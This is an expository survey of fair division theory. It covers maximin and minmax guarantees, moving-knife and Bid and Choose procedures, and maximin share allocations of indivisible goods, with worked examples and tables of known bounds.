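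Suppose Wanda and one other person divide the stock of three companies, and her utility is the middle of her three stakes because she wants a large stake in at least two companies. If her stakes are a, b and c, the other person's are 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − c, whose middle value is 1 minus her own middle stake. She therefore values the two parts of any division at exactly 1 in total, and at 1/2 each if she finds them equally good. Both of her levels are 1/2, so she can share with anyone.

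With three people, this is no longer true. Wanda could make three shares, each with half of two companies, so her maximin level is 1/2. If each share contains one whole company, all three are worth 0 to her, so her minmax level is 0.

Whenever someone's minmax level is below her maximin level, there is a person with whom she can't share in this way. With two people, she has some division into parts S and T that are both worth less to her than her maximin level. Suppose the other person wants either exactly S or exactly T, and his utility falls with the volume by which his share differs from the nearer of the two. He reaches his maximin level only with S or T, and then she has to take the other part. For Hana and Ivo, S and T are the white and the blue paint. So with two people, those who can share with anyone are exactly those whose minmax and maximin levels coincide.

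### Why there is no largest domain

In a group of any size, everyone can have the maximin level on the domain consisting of additive utilities and Ann's utility, and also on the domain consisting of additive utilities and Bob's. A domain that included both would contain Ann's and Bob's utilities, and Ann and Bob cannot both have their maximin levels when they divide ten hours. So no single domain on which the maximin level is feasible contains all the others.

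Some domains, however, can't be extended any further. For a fixed number of people, we can keep adding utilities to a domain as long as the maximin level remains feasible. Zorn's lemma shows that this process ends, because a profile contains only finitely many utilities, so any profile where the maximin level is infeasible would already have appeared at an earlier stage. The final domain depends on which utilities we add early on. For example, adding Ann's utility first excludes Bob's, and vice versa.

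For two people, the utilities that belong to every domain that can't be extended are exactly those whose minmax and maximin levels coincide. Any other utility has an opponent like the one who wants exactly S or T, and if we build a domain starting with that opponent, we have to leave the utility out.

An organiser can't promise the maximin level both to everyone with convex preferences and to people who like extremes, such as Bob. If she includes Bob, she has to exclude people who want a moderate amount, such as Ann.

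### Finding the exact division

Kuhn's rule needs at most n − 1 rounds, but the exact division for the joint domain depends on everyone's measures. The organiser still doesn't need to know how people combine their measures into a utility. If Umar reports the boundary between meadow and woodland, the organiser can give him half of each without knowing that he wants them in equal amounts.

The maximin level is easy to guarantee if each person can divide a map of the stock into finitely many parcels that are each uniform to her. LiCalzi and Nicolò study such people with additive utility, for example eaters of a chocolate chip cookie who distinguish only between dough and chips. They overlay the maps to get smaller parcels that are uniform for everyone. An organiser can then split each of these into n equal parts, one per person. Anyone who draws her map honestly gets exactly 1/n of each of her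 own parcels, whatever the others draw, so she can secure her maximin level even if her preferences are convex but not additive.

If values vary continuously, as Tara's do, maps are not enough. In *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026) study how to divide a strip-shaped cake among n people. Everyone must get a piece, possibly in several parts, that has exactly one n-th of the length and is worth at least one n-th of the cake to her. This is equivalent to giving the maximin level to people whose utility is the smaller of two measures, length and private value, each scaled to 1 for the whole cake. Their maximin level is 1/n, so each person must get at least one n-th of the length, which means nobody can get more.

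Kawase and colleagues consider procedures that can query the value of the cake to the left of a given point, or the point at which the cake to its left reaches a given value. They prove that no such procedure always finds an exact solution after finitely many queries, even for two people who value the cake identically, where the division must halve both the length and the value.

To see why, suppose that the procedure has cut the cake into some number of pieces, and that no combination of them has both half the length and half the value. The next question splits one piece in two. If the procedure chooses the point, the lengths of the new pieces are fixed, but their values depend on the answer. If the procedure names a value, the answer determines the lengths. In either case, each new combination of pieces solves the problem for at most one possible answer. There are finitely many combinations,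 so for some answer none of them works. The same argument applies to every later question, and Kawase and colleagues show that a single valuation is consistent with all these answers.

*Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families* (2016) uses a similar idea for families that each share a piece of cake and value it at the average of their members' values. It proves that if any family has two or more members, no finite procedure can always prevent envy between families, because such a procedure can question only one member at a time.

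The impossibility depends on which questions are allowed. Two people with identical utilities could use divide and choose if the divider can find, on her own, a division that halves both of her measures. The proof shows only that finitely many questions about single points cannot lead her to one. When people's tastes differ, divide and choose no longer helps, because the chooser's minmax level can be 0 if his utility is the smaller of length and value.

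Approximate solutions are still possible. *Which Unbounded Protocol for Envy Free Cake Cutting is Better?* (2015) describes Jack Robertson and William Webb's result that a finite procedure can cut a cake into any number of pieces that each person values equally, to within any desired error. The idea is to cut the cake into crumbs that are tiny by everyone's measure and distribute them among the pieces so that each person's values for the pieces stay close together. Since utilities are continuous, everyone can then come close to the maximin level. But the organiser can't tell how small the errors must be unless she knows how sensitive people's utilities are to them.

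For their own problem, Kawase and colleagues give a procedure that keeps the lengths exact and lets each person's value fall short of one n-th by at most a chosen error. With two people and an error of one percent of the cake's value, it takes 798 questions. It never needs more than 2n − 2 cuts, and some cases require that many. For example, if everyone values only the first n-th of the strip, each person needs some of that part and some of the rest, and dividing each part takes n − 1 cuts. Without the condition on length, n − 1 cuts are enough in total.

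Exact solutions are possible if people can watch moving knives. Two knives, always half the strip's length apart, start with the left half between them and move right until the right half is between them. If someone values the left half at 0.3 of the cake, she values the part between the knives at 0.3 at the start and 0.7 at the end, so at some moment she values it at exactly half. With four people, the knives stop as soon as two people value the part between the knives at half or more. These two take it, the other two take the rest, and each pair repeats the procedure. Kawase and colleagues extend this to groups of any size. They consider only length and one private measure per person, so their procedure doesn't cover people who combine several private measures.

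Even if everyone's measures are known in full, an exact division with few cuts can be hard to compute. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2019) show in *Computing exact solutions of consensus halving and the Borsuk-Ulam theorem* that using n cuts to divide a cake into two parts that each of n people considers equal in value is at least as hard as a broad class of problems about computing exact fixed points. Deciding whether fewer cuts would be enough is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Much of the difficulty comes from the limit on cuts. If people's values are constant over finitely many stretches of the cake, we can simply halve every stretch, but this may leave each person with many small pieces.

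## How much more can be promised when everyone agrees that more is better?

Kuhn's rule can promise only the first divider more than her minmax level, but it works even when one person wants the stock and another wants to be rid of it. Often people agree on whether more is better. Heirs may all prefer more land to less, and neighbours may all prefer less snow to clear. An organiser who knows this can use other rules, which promise more to many people, though not to everyone. For example, suppose Lena wants to control both companies in a region and Milan wants to control both companies in a trade. Each of them likes having more of every company, but no division puts both above their minmax levels.

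A stock is good if adding to a share never makes it worse for anyone, and bad if adding to a share never makes it better for anyone. We start with good stocks.

### The worst and the best equipartition

When more is always better, a person can turn any division into an equipartition, a division whose shares are all equally good for her. Suppose share S is worth more to her than share T. She passes a knife over S and moves whatever it has covered to T. As the knife advances, S never gets better and T never gets worse. At the end S is empty and T contains both original shares. So at some moment the two are worth the same, and this common value lies between their original values.

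If several shares are tied and another is worth less, she trims all the tied shares together, so that they stay tied, and adds the trimmings to the worse share until it catches up. If the other share is worth more, she trims it and spreads the trimmings over the tied shares until they catch up. She can bring in the shares one at a time until all n are tied, at a value at least that of her worst original share and at most that of her best.

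If she starts from the division that is best for her, she ends with an equipartition worth at least her maximin level. No equipartition can be worth more than that level, because all its shares, including the worst, have the same value. If she starts from the division that is worst for her, she ends with an equipartition worth at most her minmax level, and none can be worth less. Bogomolnaia and Moulin conclude that with monotone utility

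Maxmin(u; n) = the value of her best equipartition

minMax(u; n) = the value of her worst equipartition.

Hana and Ivo share a litre of white paint and a litre of blue. Hana values a share at the smaller of its two amounts, and Ivo values it at the larger. For each of them, a division into two is an equipartition exactly when each share contains one litre of paint in total. They disagree about which of these divisions is best. As the division moves from one colour per share to an equal split of both colours, Hana's value for each share rises from 0 to 1/2, while Ivo's falls from 1 to 1/2.

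Trimming doesn't work if losing part of a share can improve it. In an example from an earlier version of the paper by Bogomolnaia and Moulin, a person must share six hours with someone else and values x hours at x² − 4x up to three hours and at 2(x − 4)² − 5 beyond that. The only equipartitions are 1 and 5 hours, and 3 and 3 hours, with every share worth −3. No equipartition gives her maximin level, which is 0 and comes from 0 and 6 hours, or her minmax level, which is −4 and comes from 2 and 4 hours.

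### A knife on one path

In a moving-knife procedure, the organiser chooses the knife's path through the stock. With additive utility, a participant can safely call when the slice behind the knife is worth one n-th of the whole. With other utilities, this can be a poor strategy.

Suppose Ivo shares the paint with two other people, and the knife passes over all the white paint and then all the blue. The whole stock is worth 1 to him, but he can do better than calling when the slice is worth 1/3 if he plans his calls in advance. He finds the two points, at 0.5 and 1.5 litres, that cut the knife's path into three equally good slices. The first slice is half a litre of white, the second is half a litre of each colour, and the third is half a litre of blue, and each is worth 1/2 to him. He calls at the first point if nobody has called yet, and at the second if exactly one person has. If someone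 else takes the first 0.2 litres, he waits for the second point and gets 0.8 litres of white and 0.5 of blue. If both others have called by then, he gets everything that remains, which includes at least the last half-litre of blue.

This works for any monotone utility. Suppose a person receives the kth slice. The caller before her called no later than her own (k − 1)th point, because otherwise she would have called first. Her slice therefore contains the kth slice she planned, so it is at least as good. Her guarantee is the value of the equipartition along the path, which lies between her minmax and maximin levels.

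A path may contain several equipartitions, but they all have the same value. If one were worth more than another, its first slice would have to be longer. Its second slice would then start later, so it would have to end later too, and so on. Its last slice would start later than the other's and end at the same place, so it couldn't be worth more.

The organiser's choice of path can matter a great deal.

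| Path of the knife (two people) | Hana's guarantee | Ivo's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All the white paint, then all the blue | 0 | 1 |
| Both colours at the same rate | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first path gives Ivo his maximin level and Hana only her minmax level, and the second does the reverse. A path also limits which divisions are possible. If the knife takes both colours at the same rate, two people with Ivo's utility each get half a litre of each colour and value it at 1/2, although each could have had a litre of one colour.

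### When shares must be intervals

Sometimes the problem itself restricts the division to a path. People sharing a stretch of beach or a day in a meeting room may each need a single piece, so the shares must be adjacent intervals. For monotone utility, the minmax and maximin levels then coincide. Let e be the value of a person's equipartition into intervals. If every share in some other division were worth more than e, each cut would have to lie farther along than the matching cut of the equipartition, which we have just seen is impossible. For the same reason, no division has only shares worth less than e. Both levels therefore equal e, and a knife moving from one end to the other can guarantee each person their own e.

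So the maximin level is attainable here, but it is lower because there are fewer divisions to choose from. Take Umar and Tara's 12-kilometre strip, with its meadow in the west and woodland in the east. Umar's utility is the length of meadow or of woodland he gets, whichever is smaller, and his maximin level was 3 when shares could consist of several pieces. If each person must take a single stretch, the only equipartition for him is the cut in the middle, which separates the meadow from the woodland, so his maximin level is 0. He may still get more in a particular division. If Tara takes everything east of the 8.4-kilometre mark, she has slightly more than her proportional share of 36, and Umar's part is worth 2.4 to him.

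The two levels can differ if some people don't always prefer more. Ann and Bob care only about how many hours they get, so we can treat their ten hours as a single stretch of time with one cut, and they still can't both get their maximin levels.

### Bid and Choose

If shares need not be connected, fixing a path needlessly rules out most divisions. Bogomolnaia and Moulin therefore replace the path with a measure of size. The organiser decides how much each part of the stock counts, for example by its area, weight or market price, scaled so that the whole stock has size 1.

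1. Each person bids a number between 0 and 1, the smallest size she would accept.
2. The lower bidder chooses any share whose size is at most her bid. If the bids are equal, a coin decides who chooses.
3. The other person takes the rest.

Suppose a person bids t. If she wins, she takes the best share of size t. If she loses, the other person has bid t or less, so he has removed a part of size at most t. The worst case for her is that he takes the part she would miss most. A higher bid improves the first outcome and worsens the second, so her safest bid makes them equal. Her guarantee is

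Γ(u; 2) = max over t of min{ the highest u(S), the lowest u(stock without S) },

where both are taken over all shares S of size t.

Γ is a guarantee, so it can't exceed her maximin level. It is also at least her minmax level. To see why, let T be the part of size t that she would miss most at her safest bid. The rest is worth exactly Γ to her. T is worth at most Γ, because Γ is also the value of the best share of size t. So if the whole is divided into T and the rest, the better share is worth Γ to her, and her minmax level can't be higher than that.

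Suppose white and blue paint count equally, so that a share of x and y litres has size (x + y)/2. We scale utility so that the whole stock is worth 10 to everyone. If Hana bids t and wins, she gets t litres of each colour, worth 10t. If she loses, the other person may take 2t litres of one colour, which leaves her 1 − 2t litres of it and a share worth 10(1 − 2t). These two values are equal at t = 1/3, so bidding 1/3 guarantees her about 3.3.

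Ivo's best share of size t is 2t litres of one colour, worth 20t. His worst loss of size t is t litres of each colour, after which the rest is worth 10(1 − t). He should also bid 1/3, which secures him 6.7. If Hana wins the coin toss, she takes a third of a litre of each colour and leaves Ivo two thirds of each. If Ivo wins, he takes two thirds of a litre of white and leaves Hana the remaining third and all the blue. Either way, both get exactly their guaranteed levels, and no division could give both more.

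Bogomolnaia and Moulin make the same calculation for six utilities.

| Utility for x and y | Minmax level | Equal split | Bid and Choose | Maximin level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5(x + y) (additive) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 min{x, y} (Leontief) | 0 | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10√(xy) (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| (5/2)(√x + √y)² | 2.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 5√(2(x² + y²)) | 5 | 5 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 max{x, y} (anti-Leontief) | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |

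The rule doesn't improve on the minmax level for everyone. If the four companies count equally, Lena's safest bid is 1/4. With that bid she can win half of each company in a region, which doesn't give her control. If she loses, Milan can take half of one company in each region, which also leaves her without control. She and Milan each secure 0.

Moulin's 2019 seminar slides, on joint work with Bogomolnaia and Richard Stong, include an alternative version that lets the lower bidder choose a share up to the size of the other person's bid. The higher bidder is no worse off than his own bid allows, so the guarantees don't change, but the lower bidder often gets more. The slides also describe simulations in which Bid and Choose realises more of the possible gains than the moving knife. *Fair Division with money and prices* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) describes a similar rule for indivisible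 goods and cash, in which the lower bidder becomes the seller.

### Three or more people

For larger groups, a clock runs from 0 to 1. The first person to stop it, at time t, takes any share of size t and leaves. The clock then continues, and the next person to stop it may take a share as large as the time since the last stop. The last person gets what remains. Every division is possible, since people could stop the clock after intervals equal to the sizes of its shares.

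As with the knife, a person plans one stopping time for each number of people who may already have left. She chooses these times so that three outcomes (with three people) are equally good:

- the best share she can take if she stops the clock first,
- the best share she can take second, after someone has removed the part she would miss most,
- whatever is left when two others have removed the parts she would miss most.

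If others stop the clock before a participant planned to, they take less, and she can take more. Hana plans to stop the clock at 1/5 and 2/5. At the first stop she takes 0.2 litres of each colour. If two others have left by her second stop, they have taken at most 0.8 litres of each colour between them, so at least 0.2 litres of each remain. Ivo plans to stop at 1/4 and 1/2, and always gets at least half a litre of one colour.

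| Utility (three people) | Minmax level | Equal split | Bid and Choose | Maximin level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min{x, y} | 0 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| (5/2)(√x + √y)² | 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 5√(2(x² + y²)) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 max{x, y} | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |

In the last two rows, Bid and Choose guarantees the full maximin level. It did not do so with two people, when Ivo could secure 6.7 out of a possible 10.

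### Who gains

People with convex preferences can't do better than an equal split, because it gives them their maximin level. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call the opposite kind of preferences "concave". With concave preferences, the bundles that are no better than any given bundle form a convex set, so a mixture is never better than the best of its parts. Ivo's preferences are concave.

For these people the equal split is the worst possible promise. It is the average of the shares in any division, so the shares can't all be worse than it, because then their average would be worse too. Every division therefore contains a share at least as good as the equal split, and the equal split gives these people exactly their minmax level. Bid and Choose never gives them less than that and usually gives them more.

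An organiser choosing between the two rules is therefore choosing whether to favour Hana or Ivo. The organiser can also change their guarantees by changing how size is measured. Suppose white paint counts three times as much as blue, so that the litre of white has size 3/4 and the litre of blue 1/4. In a group of two, both people's safest bid falls to 1/5. Hana can win a fifth of a litre of each colour, but if she loses, the other person can take 0.8 litres of blue, leaving 0.2 litres. Ivo can win 0.8 litres of blue. In litres, Hana's guarantee falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and Ivo's rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Their guarantees always add up to 1, and Ivo's part of that total grows as the colours count more unequally.

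Market prices are an obvious choice of measure, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin concede that the rule leaves the designer "perhaps too much flexibility". On the other hand, it gives everyone the same role, whereas under Kuhn's rule much depends on who divides first. Bid and Choose also reveals more about people's tastes than a moving knife, since everyone except the last person has to pick a particular share.

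### Tasks

When the stock is bad, the bids work in reverse. Each person names the largest size she would accept, and the highest bidder takes a share of at least that size. With a knife or a clock, people drop out one by one, and the last to drop out takes the share.

Suppose Xenia and a colleague must cover a shop's till and its phone for one day. She can do both at once, so her burden is the longer of the times she spends on each. An equal split gives her a burden of half a day, which is her maximin level. Her minmax level is a full day, her burden if each of them takes one job. If both jobs count equally, she should bid 2/3, which guarantees her a burden of at most two thirds of a day. If she wins, she does both jobs together for two thirds of a day. If she loses, her colleague does at least two thirds of the work, which leaves her at most two thirds of a day, possibly all on one job.

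Ivo also secures two thirds, because of a symmetry. If we reverse the sign of a utility function, its maximin and minmax levels change sign and swap places. With two people, the guarantees from the moving knife and from Bid and Choose only change sign. With three or more people, this is still true of the moving knife but not of Bid and Choose.

### Can any other guarantee do better?

A guarantee is unimprovable if no other guarantee is at least as high for every utility function and higher for some. When the stock consists of commodities and more is always better, the equal split is unimprovable, because if n − 1 people are like Hana and each gets one n-th of every commodity, the last person gets no more than one n-th of each.

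In the 2019 slides, Moulin states without proof a theorem that the Bid and Choose guarantee is also unimprovable for two people. In the later journal paper, Bogomolnaia and Moulin conjecture that it is unimprovable for any number of people. The two-person case has a short proof.

Let g be the level that a person secures under Bid and Choose with her safest bid t. We know that no share of size t or less is worth more than g to her, and that there is a part T of size t without which the stock is worth only g. (If no T achieves this exactly, one that comes as close as we like will do.) Now suppose that the other person is content with any share that contains all of T, and with any share of size at least 1 − t. His utility could be

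v(S) = max{ size(S ∩ T)/t, size(S)/(1 − t) },

so that he is content when it is at least 1. He can make sure of this by bidding t. If he wins, he takes T, and if he loses, a share of size at least 1 − t remains. Any guarantee at least as high as Bid and Choose must therefore make him content too. If he has all of T, her share is worth at most g. If he has a share of size at least 1 − t, hers has size at most t, and again it is worth at most g. So no such guarantee can promise her more than g.

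For example, we can limit Hana to a third of a litre by pairing her with someone who wants either two thirds of the white paint or two thirds of all the paint. A similar opponent settles the case of two people who share tasks.

With three people, the same idea works for Hana if both of the others are content with either 0.4 litres of white or 1.2 litres of paint in total. Each can secure this by planning to stop the clock at 1/5 and 2/5. If both have 0.4 litres of white, Hana has at most 0.2 litres of white. If one has 1.2 litres in total, the other has at least 0.4, so at most 0.4 litres remain for Hana. Either way, she has at most 0.2 litres of one of the colours, which is exactly the amount Bid and Choose guarantees her.

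This construction assumes that Hana's planned stops are equally spaced. Other utilities may require unequal steps, and the general conjecture appears to be open for three or more people. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also ask for a description of all the unimprovable guarantees on domains where the maximin level is infeasible. That question was still largely open when they revised their paper on joint production in May 2026.

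## Which utility functions allow the maximin level when goods cannot be cut?

Besides land, an estate may include goods that cannot be cut, such as a house, a car or paintings. With such indivisible goods, additive utility no longer ensures that everyone can have the maximin level, so most researchers study what fraction of it can be guaranteed. Depending on the utility functions allowed, that fraction ranges from nearly all of it to none.

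### The order of the levels reverses

When a stock is divisible, the minmax level never exceeds the maximin level, and with additive utility both equal the proportional share. With indivisible goods, additive utility ensures only that

Maxmin(u; n) ≤ u(stock)/n ≤ minMax(u; n).

Both inequalities are strict if a person cannot divide the goods into equally good shares. Suppose Yara shares three paintings with one other person and values them at 5, 4 and 2. Her most even division puts the first painting in one share and the remaining two in the other, so the shares are worth 5 and 6 to her. Her maximin level is 5, her proportional share is 5.5, and her minmax level is 6.

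Two people with Yara's values can't both get 5.5, so neither the proportional share nor the minmax level can still be guaranteed to everyone. Kuhn's rule fails because it requires the divider to make shares they value equally.

### One person who differs from the rest

Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) note in *Fair Enough* that divide and choose still gives two people with additive utility their maximin levels. The better part is worth at least half of the whole to the chooser, and his maximin level is at most half.

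Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021) point out in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* that the same idea works for a group of any size n if all but one person have the same utility. One of the people with the same utility divides the goods, and the person who differs picks first. His best share is worth at least one n-th of the whole to him, and the others accept any share.

### Three people and nine goods

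In 2014, Procaccia and Wang constructed cases, for every number of people from three upwards, in which people with additive utility cannot all have the maximin level. Several groups of researchers had earlier searched for such cases by computer and found none. Procaccia and Wang's three-person case has twelve goods and a tiny shortfall from the maximin level. Feige and colleagues later found a three-person case with nine goods and a larger shortfall.

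Suppose Rita, Colin and Petra share goods 1 to 9, which we write in a square with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9. They value the goods as follows.

| Goods | Rita | Colin | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 16, 23 | 1, 16, 22 | 1, 15, 23 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 26, 4, 10 | 26, 4, 9 | 25, 4, 10 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 12, 19, 9 | 13, 20, 9 | 13, 20, 9 |

Each person's values add up to 120, and each person can divide the goods into three shares that they value at 40 each, so all three have a maximin level of 40. Rita divides the goods by rows, Colin by columns, and Petra into {2, 4}, {3, 5, 7} and {1, 6, 8, 9}. The next table lists each person's value for every share in these three divisions.

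| Division | Rita | Colin | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 | 39, 39, 42 |
| Columns | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |
| Petra's shares | 42, 39, 39 | 42, 39, 39 | 40, 40, 40 |

In every row of this table, two people need the same share to reach 40, so one of them must settle for 39.

To rule out all other divisions, we give each good the highest of its three values. These highest values add up to 122. In a division that satisfies everyone, each share is worth at least 40 by these values, so none is worth more than 42.

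- If some share has only two goods, they must be goods 2 and 4, because no other pair is worth between 40 and 42. This pair is worth 42, so the other two shares are worth exactly 40. Good 3 is worth 23 and reaches 40 only together with goods 5 and 7, which gives Petra's division.
- Otherwise, every share has three goods. The share with good 9 must be the bottom row or the right-hand column, each of which is worth 42. The others are again worth exactly 40, and good 4 reaches 40 only with the rest of its row or the rest of its column. The division therefore consists of the rows or the columns.

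All the values are whole numbers, so in every division someone gets at most 39, which is 39/40 of the maximin level. Feige and colleagues also prove that the shortfall is never larger with three people and nine goods, and that three people can always get their full maximin levels when there are eight goods or fewer.

*When Can the Maximin Share Guarantee Be Guaranteed?* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2016) explains a more general method using four people and 14 goods. The goods are placed in a square of four rows and four columns so that every row and every column is worth 1, and no other division gives four shares worth 1 each. Two people then value the first three goods in the last column slightly less, and the bottom good in that column more by the same total. For them, every column is still worth 1, but only the last row is worth at least 1. The other two people have the same preferences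 with rows and columns exchanged. If we divide by rows, the first two people both need the last row, and if we divide by columns, the other two both need the last column. Any other division leaves someone with a share worth less than 1, because the adjustments are too small to make up the shortfall.

Such a square can also be used to build division problems that are hard to solve. Gupta and Seetharaman (2026), in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete*, construct a case with five people in which any solution must give each person one row. At least two people are then short by the same amount T. Extra goods worth 2T in total can make up both shortfalls only if they split into two groups of equal value, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a classic hard problem. With a more elaborate construction, they prove that even for five people with additive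 utility, deciding whether everyone can have the maximin level is as hard as any problem that a fast algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to problems like this one.

### How rare such cases are

Counterexamples depend on exact coincidences, and tiny random changes in people's values are very likely to remove them. Kurokawa and colleagues (2016) draw each person's values at random from her own distribution, which must not be too narrow. As the number of people or goods grows, the probability that everyone can have the maximin level approaches 1. If there are many goods per person, giving each good to someone who values it unusually highly is enough. With fewer goods, Kurokawa and colleagues match people with goods near the top of their rankings.

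Spliddit's creators, whose website divided goods among its users, relied on both kinds of result. They promised each user at least two thirds of her maximin level and said she would very probably get all of it.

### A simple way to guarantee half

Fractions of the maximin level are more meaningful with additive utility than with general utilities, and half of the level is easy to guarantee. *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps that most procedures use, one of which is to scale everyone's values so that each person's maximin level is 1.

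1. If a single good is worth at least 1/2 to someone, she takes it and leaves. This doesn't lower anyone else's maximin level. In another person's best division, the good belongs to one share, and she can add the rest of that share to a second one. She then has one share fewer, and each is worth at least 1.
2. When no such good remains, an organiser puts goods into a bag one at a time until someone values the bag at 1/2 or more. She takes it and leaves, and the organiser starts a new bag.

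The second step adapts the moving-knife method to indivisible goods. Everyone still waiting valued the bag at less than 1/2 before the last good went in, and valued that good at less than 1/2, so they value the whole bag at less than 1. If k people were sharing goods worth at least k to each of them, the goods left are worth more than k − 1 to each of the other k − 1 people, so the process can continue until everyone has a share.

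To do better, we first pretend that everyone ranks the goods in the same order. We sort each person's values from highest to lowest and treat values in the same position on every list as belonging to the same imaginary good. After dividing the imaginary goods, we let people pick real goods. Whoever received the best imaginary good picks first, whoever received the second best picks second, and so on. At the tenth pick, only nine goods are gone, so the person picking can find one at least as good as her tenth best, which is what the tenth imaginary good was worth to her. Nobody therefore does worse than in the imaginary division.

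The common order lets us give away pairs as well as single goods. Suppose n people remain and one of them is content with the nth and (n + 1)th goods. If any other person divides the goods into n shares, two of the best n + 1 goods must be in the same share. She can swap those two for the nth and (n + 1)th goods without making any other share worse. After we give away that pair, she still has n − 1 shares at least as good as before.

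Huang and Zhou (2025), in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, use similar rules for three and four goods and start each bag with one very valuable good and two less valuable ones. They prove that everyone can have 7/9 of the maximin level, and they checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. At this fraction, a bag may be worth so much to the people still waiting that they can no longer divide the remaining goods into enough full shares. The proof therefore follows an imaginary division for each waiting person in which some shares may fall short, and shows that value in the other shares can make up for the shortfall.

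### What additive utility allows

With additive utility, 7/9 is the largest fraction of the maximin level that anyone has proved can be guaranteed for groups of every size. In *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, Ezra and Garbuz (2026) use an example with four people and eleven goods to prove that no fraction above 20/21 can be guaranteed in general. We know more about particular group sizes.

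| Number of people | Fraction that everyone can always have | Upper limit from known counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 | 39/40 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 20/21 |
| Any number | 7/9 | 20/21 |

In November 2026, two groups independently proved that the best possible fraction approaches 1 as the number of people, n, grows. The proofs are in Feige and Grinberg's *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* and in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* by Lin, Liu and colleagues. The convergence can't be very fast, since Ezra and Garbuz show that for large n the shortfall is sometimes at least a constant divided by (log n)².

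Large groups are easier to satisfy, and Feige and Grinberg's proof is simplest when there are only a few kinds of goods and all of them are valuable. After we round values down slightly, only a limited number of different utilities remain, so in a large group many people must share the same one. We start with a division that suits the largest class of people with the same rounded utility. Feige and Grinberg prove that we can split this division and the maximin division of anyone else into small matching blocks, where matching blocks have the same number of shares and the same number of goods of each kind. By rearranging the goods inside a block, we can turn shares that suit the large class into shares that suit the other person, without changing the rest of the division. After enough such exchanges, only a few people outside the large class still need a share, and there are plenty left that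 they would accept.

Lin and colleagues bound the shortfall by a constant times the eighth root of (log log n)/(log n). This root is still above 0.6 for a group of 10¹⁰⁰ people, so the result gives little information about groups of ordinary size. The result also applies to chores, where the guarantee is that no one bears more than some multiple of their maximin burden. The smallest multiple known to work for every group size is 13/11, and Ezra and Garbuz show that no multiple below 31/30 is always possible.

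Feige and Grinberg prove in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (2026) that, among n people, all but at most a constant times (log n)² can have the full maximin level.

All these fractions are hard to use in practice because a person's maximin level is hard to compute when there are many goods. In 1987, Theodore Hill proposed a more cautious guarantee. Li, Moulin and colleagues (2023), in *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads*, define Hill's share as the lowest maximin level among all additive utilities whose most valuable good is worth a given fraction of the total. If two people share the goods and one values her best good at 40 percent of the total, this lowest level is also 40 percent. Hill calculated a lower bound on this level for groups of every size. Evangelos Markakis and Christos-Alexandros Psomas later proved that everyone can be guaranteed this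 bound at the same time, even if their best goods are worth different fractions. A person can easily check whether the goods she receives meet it.

### Submodular, XOS and subadditive utility

Many people value a good less if they already have similar ones. Three classes of utility functions describe this, and each includes the one before it.

Utility is submodular if a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller bundle contained in it. For example, a household may value its first bicycle at 100, a second at 60 and a third at 20.

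Utility is XOS, or fractionally subadditive, if it is the maximum of several additive utilities. The landowner who chooses between grazing and holiday cottages has this kind of utility for land. With indivisible goods, suppose someone will spend a weekend either camping or playing music. A tent and a sleeping bag are each worth 1 for camping, and a violin and a music stand are each worth 1 for playing. The sleeping bag adds nothing if she has only the violin, but it adds 1 if she also has the tent, so her utility is not submodular.

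The widest class is subadditive utility, under which two bundles are never worth more together than separately. Suppose a collector values any one or two of three vases at 1 and all three at 2. This utility is subadditive but not XOS. If it were XOS, some additive utility would give all three vases a value of 2 and no pair a value above 1. But each vase belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' values under that additive utility would add up to 4, and at least one pair would be worth more than 1.

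An example with four goods shows how these classes limit what we can guarantee. Suppose Lena and Milan again divide a bakery and a brewery in the north and a bakery and a brewery in the south, but each company must now go entirely to one person. Lena wants both companies from the same region, and Milan wants both from the same trade. We can describe Lena's preference with three different utility functions.

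| What Lena gets | Submodular | XOS | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two companies in different regions | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both companies in a region, or more | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Her maximin level | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Milan's utilities are the same, with trades in place of regions. If Lena has both companies in a region, Milan has at most one company in each trade, so they can't both reach the maximin level. In the submodular case, one of them gets at most 3/4 of it, and in the XOS case at most 1/2. *On MMS allocations with few items* (Feige, 2026) gives the XOS example and a submodular construction like this one. In the monotone case, one of them gets nothing, so no positive fraction can be guaranteed to both, just as when they could split each company.

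These examples also show that the reversed order of the levels depends on additivity. In the submodular case, if Lena divides the companies into bakeries and breweries, each share is worth 3 to her, so her minmax level is at most 3, below her maximin level of 4.

The best known fractions for groups of any size are as follows.

| Utility | Fraction that everyone can always have | Upper limit from known counterexamples |
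|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7/9 | 20/21 |
| Submodular | 10/27 | 2/3 |
| XOS | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | A constant divided by log* n | 1/2 |
| Monotone | 0 | 0 |

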